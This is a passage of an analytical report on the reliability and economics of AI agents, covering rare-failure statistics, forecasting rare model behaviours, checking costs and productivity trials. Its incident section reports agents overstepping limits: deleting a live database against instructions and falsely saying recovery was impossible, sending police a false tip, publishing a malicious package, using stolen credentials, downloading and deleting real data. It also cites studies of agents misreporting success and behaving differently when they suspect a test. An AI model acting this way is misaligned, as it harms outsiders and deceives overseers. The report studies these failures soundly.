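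The firm probably wouldn't see this in its own records. At 1,000 invoices a week, it has about a 60% chance of going five years without losing the database, and during those years the agent would seem to cost $0.75 per job. Expected loss also understates the problem for a firm that couldn't survive losing $1 million, because small savings on other jobs can't make up for going out of business.

### One in a million, a million times

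Rare failures become likely when an agent runs often enough. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a certain failure, and the runs are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a million runs is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

A failure that occurs on average once in a million runs has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 100,000 runs and a 95% chance in three million. If 1,000 firms each run the same agent 1,000 times, each firm has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but the developer has a 63% chance that at least one firm will see it. Large AI services answer billions of queries a day, and at a billion a day such a failure would happen about 1,000 times.

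If the failures were correlated and always affected 100 runs at once, the chance of seeing any in a million runs would be about 1%, but when they did occur, the firm or developer would have 100 failures to deal with.

### What testing can show

By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without that failure, and the runs must resemble real use. That is feasible for invoices, but if each task takes ten hours, a single copy of the agent would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

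Severe failures usually call for a much stricter limit. Suppose the invoice firm will accept an expected loss of $0.10 per job from database deletions, and each deletion costs $1 million. The deletion rate must then be below one in ten million jobs. Showing this would take about 30 million runs without a deletion, which is nearly 600 years of the firm's invoices.

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs whose failure could kill people. Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion hours of flight, and showing that a program meets this standard would take some 340,000 years of failure-free testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from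 how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but Butler and Finelli found that these models still need far too much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program may be ultra-reliable, but its makers often have no rigorous way to show it. Safety engineers have largely accepted this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

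The argument is about extreme requirements, so some measurement is still worthwhile. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The same arithmetic applies to agents because it doesn't depend on how the software works. A firm can test whether an agent misreads fewer than one invoice in 1,000, but it can't practically run enough tests to show that the agent deletes a database less than once in ten million tasks.

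Agents are harder to certify than the flight software of 1993 in other ways. Engineers can inspect conventional code and prove parts of it correct, but nobody can yet do this with the billions of learned numbers that determine a language model's behaviour. When the developer replaces the model, the old model's clean runs are not direct evidence about the new one. Agents also meet a far wider range of situations than a flight computer does, so it is hard to know whether a test resembles real use.

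Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. The comparison covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models behaved well less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

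A clean record on a test that makes agents look worse than they are would still be good evidence that they are safe. But tests can also miss the dangerous situation. Anthropic found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of several serious incidents, described below. Anthropic had never tested agents on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

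Reducing the harm is often better than trying to prove that the failure is rare. The invoice firm doesn't need 30 million test runs if the agent has no permission to delete the database, or if the firm keeps a backup that the agent can't access. Rabanser and colleagues consider it especially important to have ways of undoing an agent's actions, when possible, if nobody reviews its work before it takes effect.

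### Forecasting from the most failure-prone cases

The 3/n rule uses very little of the information in a test because it treats all runs without a failure alike, even though some may have come much closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet happened.

They start from the chance that a particular query produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so a query that looks safe on one attempt can still carry some risk. The method has five steps:

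1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 1,000, that resemble those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query. One way is to sample many answers and count the bad ones. A cheaper way is to choose one specific bad answer and calculate its probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
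4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line. The logarithm of the highest probability then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

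Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third, so the forecast takes off another third at each step. (The real method fits ten points rather than two.)

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer from the riskiest query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
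| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

An ordinary test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries have an elicitation probability above some threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries produces a bad answer when the model answers each once:

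aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for tens or hundreds of thousands. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table converts the average forecast errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

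| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 300 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. With samples of 900 and a target of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of 1,000 or more on average, though mostly when the probabilities were tiny. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

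The team also tested the method on multiple-choice questions in which a model chose between two actions, one of which would, for example, give it more power or avoid a shutdown. They varied the instructions that gave the model its role, such as sales or medical assistant. The method's forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

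These forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and their forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest.

Applying the method to agents would take more computation. The experiments used single questions, and in most of them the researchers could calculate the probability of a bad answer without generating any text. That shortcut isn't available for long tasks, because an agent can delete a database in countless ways. Attempting 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than three times as many as the 3/n rule requires for a failure rate of one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries that are clearly not among the riskiest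 to save computation, which might also help with agents.

The method can't predict failures whose causes are missing from the sample. If an agent deletes files only when a backup tool returns an empty list, and no test task includes that fault, the ten riskiest tasks contain no information about the deletions. The forecast is most convincing for failures that occur at low rates across many similar requests, and least convincing for those that require a very unusual combination of circumstances.

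### Documented incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. He discovered the loss quickly and recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

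Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know until Anthropic told them. In another case, a test model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, according to an Axios report cited in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

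Anthropic had already disclosed more serious harm from four incidents in tests of models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets but had access to the real internet by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

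The table shows how long some of these failures went unnoticed.

| Incident | Consequence | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Lost a live database, later recovered | Probably a day or less |
| False murder tip, July 2026 | None known: the tip went to spam and never reached investigators | Police learned of it after 81 days |
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | None known: the State Department processed none | The department learned of the first after about five months, and the others after one to two |
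| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic found it after about seven months |

Lemkin had an obvious reason to notice a missing database. In the other cases, the effects were on outsiders, who had no reason to suspect an AI model, and the people running the model weren't looking for such effects. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a firm that waits for complaints will probably hear about damage to its own data long before it hears about damage to anyone else's.

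Some of the outcomes also depended on luck. If the false tip had got past the spam filter, it could have wasted detectives' time or hurt a victim's family. A near miss like this can reveal as much about an agent as an accident does. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that AI developers copy aviation's anonymous reporting system, through which pilots and others report errors that might have caused an accident.

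### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Most incident reports don't include the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Twenty mistaken visa applications would be alarming if the model had attempted 100 web forms, but much less so if it had attempted ten million.

Even when the number of runs is available, the failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic found its first three hacking incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500. The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. With the fourth incident included, the rate is seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Both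 rates cover nearly the same failures, and neither measures how often the agent would fail in a particular firm's work.

The rate was much higher in a different setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a single hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

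Failure rates also vary with the setting in ordinary coding work, though by less. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to search real coding sessions for agents that seriously misrepresented their success. The search found such agents in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The two sets of sessions involved different models and different work, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

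A more useful approach is to split the rate into two parts:

failure rate = chance that the dangerous situation arises × chance that the agent fails in it

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways in about 30%. Suppose such a situation arises once in 100,000 runs of ordinary use. A model that fails in 30% of those situations would fail about once in 330,000 runs overall, and ruling out that failure rate by ordinary testing would take a million runs without a failure. Measuring the 30% to within ten percentage points takes only about 80 runs of the simulation, and a firm may be able to estimate from its logs how often the situation arises.

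This makes some rare failures practical to study, but only after somebody has thought of the situation or an incident has revealed it. The simulation may also differ from the real situation. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do on the real internet.

Reported incidents will probably become more common whether or not agents become more dangerous. According to Aydogan, the Trump administration began requiring AI companies in October 2026 to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Unless the companies also publish how many runs their agents make, a rise in reported incidents could come from more dangerous agents or from fuller reporting and heavier use of the same agents.

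## What checking costs and when delegation pays

A firm that knows roughly how often an agent fails still has to decide whether to give it a task and whether to check the result. If checking takes too long, the firm would do better to have a person do the work from the start.

### A simple cost model

The model measures everything in minutes of a person's time:

- H is how long a person takes to do the task.
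- a is the cost of running the agent.
- v is how long a person takes to check the result.
- p is the agent's success rate.
- d is the share of failures that the check catches.
- L is the loss from a failure that the check misses.

If a person redoes the task after every caught failure, and the check never rejects good work, delegating the task costs on average

cost with a check = a + v + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

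Suppose a task takes a person two hours and running the agent costs as much as five minutes of that person's time. A half-hour check catches 90% of failures, and each missed failure loses the firm ten hours. The average failure then adds 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 600 = 168 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time, delegation uses the equivalent of 5 + 30 + 0.5 × 168 = 119 minutes on average, so the firm saves one minute.

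Without a check, every failure gets through, and the cost is a + (1 − p)L.

| Success rate | By hand | Agent with a check | Agent without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 min | 119 min | 305 min |
| 80% | 120 min | 69 min | 125 min |
| 90% | 120 min | 52 min | 65 min |
| 95% | 120 min | 43 min | 35 min |
| 99% | 120 min | 37 min | 11 min |

The check is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × d × (L − H) > v

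The left side is the chance that the check catches a failure, multiplied by what the firm saves by catching it. In this example, skipping the check is cheaper when the agent succeeds more than about 93% of the time.

As long as the firm keeps checking, a better agent can't bring the time spent below 35 minutes. To save more, the firm has to stop checking, and it should first be confident that the success rate is above 93%. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 43 varied tasks in a row without a failure. The firm also needs a good estimate of L, which is harder to get because L is an average, and one rare disaster can raise it far above anything in the firm's records.

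### How the answer changes

The next table uses the same two-hour task and a check that still catches 90% of failures, but varies the cost of a missed failure and how long the check takes.

| Cost of a missed failure | Length of the check | Delegating with a check beats doing it by hand above | Skipping the check is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 30 min | 36% | 72% |
| 10 hours | 10 min | 38% | 98% |
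| 10 hours | 30 min | 49% | 93% |
| 10 hours | 60 min | 67% | 86% |
| 100 hours | 30 min | 88% | 99.4% |

If the check takes 90 minutes and a missed failure loses the firm ten hours, checking is never the best choice. The firm should do the task by hand if the agent's success rate is below 81% and delegate it without a check if the rate is higher.

If a missed failure loses the firm 100 hours, delegating a task to an agent with an 80% success rate takes 177 minutes on average, compared with 120 minutes to do it by hand. Most of that time comes from the one failure in ten that the check misses. A check that caught 99% of failures instead of 90% would cut the average to 71 minutes. With the original check, the agent would have to succeed about 95% of the time to achieve the same result.

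A firm can also choose how carefully to check, and a quick look is often better than either a full review or none. Suppose that each half hour of checking catches 90% of the remaining failures. With a ten-hour loss, the best check lasts about 38 minutes at a 50% success rate, 26 minutes at 80% and eight minutes at 95%. Above 97%, the firm should not check at all.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a very similar model, in which each worker chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check. They prove that small differences in how well people check can abruptly change what they do. In the example above, an employee who needs 80 minutes to check the work should check it at success rates between 79% and 81%, while one who needs 90 minutes should never check it.

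Huang and colleagues also show that an employee who is neither lazy nor too trusting of the agent can leave their employer worse off by skipping checks. Suppose the employee bears only 200 minutes of the 600-minute loss from a missed failure. At an 80% success rate, skipping the half-hour check lowers the employee's own expected time, including losses, from 61 minutes to 45. But it raises the total expected time for the task from 69 minutes to 125, which is more than it was before the firm had an agent.

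The basic model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Repairs.** Fixing a failed attempt can be quicker than starting again, as METR found with code that passed its tests. If repairs took a third of the original time, delegation at a 50% success rate would cost 83 minutes instead of 119.
- **Good work that the checker rejects.** If the checker rejects one good result in ten and somebody redoes it, delegation at an 80% success rate costs 78 minutes instead of 69.
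- **Human error.** A person who makes an unnoticed ten-hour mistake in one task out of 20 really costs 150 minutes per task, not 120, which makes delegation look better.

### Checking longer tasks

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so the saving from delegation depends on task length even if checking always takes the same fraction of the task's time. The table is for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's. As in the first example, a check takes a quarter as long as the task, and a missed failure loses five times as much time as the task takes.

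| Length of task | Success rate | Share of time saved | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90% | 57% | 17 min |
| 1 hour | 84% | 49% | 29 min |
| 2 hours | 75% | 36% | 44 min |
| 4 hours | 64% | 20% | 48 min |
| 8 hours | 50% | 1% | 4 min |
| 16 hours | 36% | None | A loss of about 3 hours |

This agent saves the most time per task on tasks of three or four hours, less than half its 50% horizon, but it saves the largest share of the time on short tasks. On tasks as long as the 50% horizon, checking and rework use up almost all the time saved. Doubling the horizon would double every task length in the table, so longer horizons still bring real savings.

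Checking may also take a larger fraction of the time as tasks get longer. If checking the four-hour task took half as long as doing it, delegation would cost slightly more than working by hand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking stays expensive while automation gets cheaper because experts are scarce and the results of a decision can take a long time to appear. The paper predicts that firms will deploy unverified work rather than slow down.

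A person who delegates a long task may also know less about it when checking the result. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raise programmers' productivity but harm their understanding. In the model, poorer understanding would raise v, lower d or both.

Time horizons don't include any of these costs. METR says that to convert a horizon into time saved, researchers would have to measure how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them, checking their output and doing the rest by hand.

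### Trials with programmers

METR measured AI's overall effect on programmers in early 2025, with models that are now long out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours on average, and the researchers randomly chose which ones each developer could use AI for. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

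Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Firms that ask their staff how much time AI saves may therefore get badly misleading answers.

Checking caused part of the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI wrote, most reported making major changes to it, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their code very well, so H was small and the AI could save them little time. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

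METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had largely failed to produce a reliable measurement. They estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

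The true savings are probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

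Time per task had also become harder to define, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing people and tasks, and the estimated speed-up rose from 6% to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

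METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everybody the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

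That compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. The task is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run the program and time it. A better model may save much less time on work that somebody has to read closely.

### What review does to a 90-fold speed-up

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time review and rework take in other professions. The researchers collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and asked experts to compare models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the time estimates, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's work.

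Their formula is the cost model above with d set to 1, which means the reviewer catches every failure. A model fails whenever the expert doesn't prefer its work to the professional's. The last column assumes the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up before review | After review, one attempt | After review, repeated attempts |
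|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 finished its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but once review and rework were included, using it reduced the total time by only about 11%. With GPT-4o, review took more time than the model saved.

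These estimates understate the models' usefulness in one way, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18% of all tasks. If only those cases needed redoing, GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues add that reviewers would get quicker with practice, and that the estimates leave out the time it takes to review a professional's work.

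The estimates are generous in other ways. Repeated attempts help less if the model keeps failing the same tasks, as it often does. The estimates also assume that reviewers catch every failure. If reviewers missed one failure in ten, and each missed failure cost five times as much as the task, using GPT-5 for one attempt would be slower than working without it, at 0.88 times the speed. The estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

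Newer models fail less often, but that doesn't shorten the 109-minute expert review. A model as fast as GPT-5 that never failed would make these tasks only about 3.6 times as fast if an expert still reviewed every one. Further gains would require quicker or fewer reviews.

### The queue for code review

Software companies ran into this limit during 2025 and 2026, because a colleague normally reviews each change before it becomes part of the product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code and submit 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

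Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Their data end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the latest models.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers. Three generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous agents, together raised coding activity by 180%, but the gain in released software was much smaller. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in the rest of the process, which means human effort limits how much gets finished.

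One software company kept up with a growing number of changes by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there after the technology chief set a target of doubling the number of changes per developer. The company reached the target in ten months. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

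| | Early on | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly.

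This may have been a sensible response, since in the model the best amount of checking falls as an agent's success rate rises, particularly if mistakes are easy to reverse, as they often are in software. But a count of reversals includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

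The agents were cheap by comparison. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main tool, reached $856 per developer per month, or roughly $20 per change. At $100 an hour, $20 would buy 12 minutes of a reviewer's time.

When a stranger submits AI-written work to an open-source project, the stranger saves time but the project's volunteers have to check the work. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said they had more changes to review, and 25.9% described low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers as a major problem. The sender has little reason to check the work first, because v and much of L fall on the volunteers.

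### When checking is almost free

The calculation is very different if a program can recognise good work with certainty. The agent can try again after each failure, nobody has to redo anything and no failure gets through. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the average cost of a good result is

cost with a perfect checker = (a + v) / p

If each attempt takes five minutes and a perfect checker adds no time, an agent that succeeds one time in ten needs an average of 50 minutes per good result. That is less than the 69 minutes needed by the agent in the first example, which succeeded 80% of the time but required a half-hour human check. For a two-hour task, the agent with the perfect checker breaks even at a success rate of 4%.

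*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. No person could check that much by reading, but the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

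With any proof of this kind, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. This takes expertise, but it takes hardly any longer for a long proof than for a short one, whereas an expert reviewing a report or a large software change has to read more as the work gets longer. (Understanding a long proof is another matter.)

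Failed attempts must also be harmless. An agent negotiating a contract can't make 50 attempts with the same customer, even if the firm could recognise the best one immediately.

Even with a perfect checker, some tasks would take too many attempts to be practical. A task ten times as long as the agent's 50% horizon would take about 1,000 attempts on average under Ord's constant-hazard curve. It would take seven or eight under a logistic curve with GPT-5's slope, which gives a 13% success rate at that length. Both figures assume independent attempts, so they are too low for tasks that the agent fails every time.

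Most work has a check that is cheap but incomplete:

| Work | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Run the proof checker | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Finding the factors of a large number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| Making a program faster | Time it and compare its output with the old version's | Errors on inputs that nobody tried |
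| Fixing a software fault | Run the tests | Unreadable code and faults outside the tests |
| Entering an invoice | Compare the total with the order | The right total in the wrong account |
| Writing a legal opinion or a business plan | None | Most of what matters |

A program can check work completely only if somebody has stated exactly what counts as correct. Mathematicians do this when they write the statement of a theorem in Lean. A firm that wants the same certainty about its payroll software would first have to write down every rule the software should follow, which could take longer than writing the software. But the firm could then use those rules to check every later version.

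### What AI checkers add and miss

Where no exact check exists, a second AI model can review the work cheaply. This has quickly become normal in software. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that its Copilot tool has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on the site involve an agent.

A mediocre check can be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing. Suppose an AI review costs the equivalent of one minute and catches 60% of failures, while the half-hour human check catches 90%. In the two-hour example with an 80% success rate, delegation costs the equivalent of 68 minutes with only the AI review and 69 with only the human check. At a 90% success rate, the AI review is clearly better, at 37 minutes compared with 52.

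The AI review does much worse when mistakes waste a lot of time. If a missed failure wastes 100 hours, delegation at an 80% success rate takes 500 minutes on average with the AI review and 177 with the human check. Both are worse than doing the task by hand.

AI checks seem most useful for faults that are obvious on inspection. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. They then told it to convert each document to images and inspect them before finishing, among other checks. The squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts also preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. However, the model still missed many errors it had been told to look for.

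Judging overall quality is harder. OpenAI trained a model to choose the better of two pieces of work on GDPval, and its choices matched an expert's 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71%). Because experts often disagree, a human check on this kind of work is also far from perfect. When GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's, another expert preferred GPT-5's in 23% of ratings.

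AI graders share many errors with the models they grade, so a grader may agree with experts on most work and still approve the failures the agent is likely to produce. He et al. note that researchers have only begun to evaluate the AI reviewers that are replacing people in code review.

Adding a human check after an AI check can take more time than it saves if the failures the AI misses are also harder for people to spot. In the two-hour example with an 80% success rate, the AI review removes 60% of the failures, so 91% of the work that reaches a person is good. A half-hour human check that still caught 90% of the remaining failures would save 39 minutes on average, so it would be just worth doing. If the reviewer caught only 60% of them, the check would save 26 minutes on average but take 30 minutes.

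## Success on real delegated work

Whether delegation is worthwhile for a firm depends on how often an agent succeeds at the firm's own work. Benchmarks are only an indirect guide to this because their tasks are tidier than most jobs. By late 2026, several organisations had measured agents on work that somebody needed or had paid for. Agents got much better at this work over the year, but they still failed far more often than METR's time horizons would suggest.

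### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. The company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
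|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September, describes the method, which the company has since updated. An AI agent reviews past sessions and classifies each task as a success or a failure. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The September figures left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those made up a quarter of all tasks, a published rate of 46% would fit a true rate anywhere from 35% to 60%. The classifier may also count some silent errors as successes, since AI judges tend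 to accept the claims in a confident closing message.

In the six months before the September report, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents could fit that description and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody helps them.

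OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful at a 46% success rate, although in the previous section's main example an agent had to succeed 49% of the time before delegation beat doing the work by hand. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. One likely reason researchers value the agents is that they can often rescue a stalled attempt with a short instruction instead of redoing the task. Researchers also run agents in parallel, and more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four at once.

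### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure capability alone. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its work to three fifths, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agent hasn't improved. That increase is nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported.

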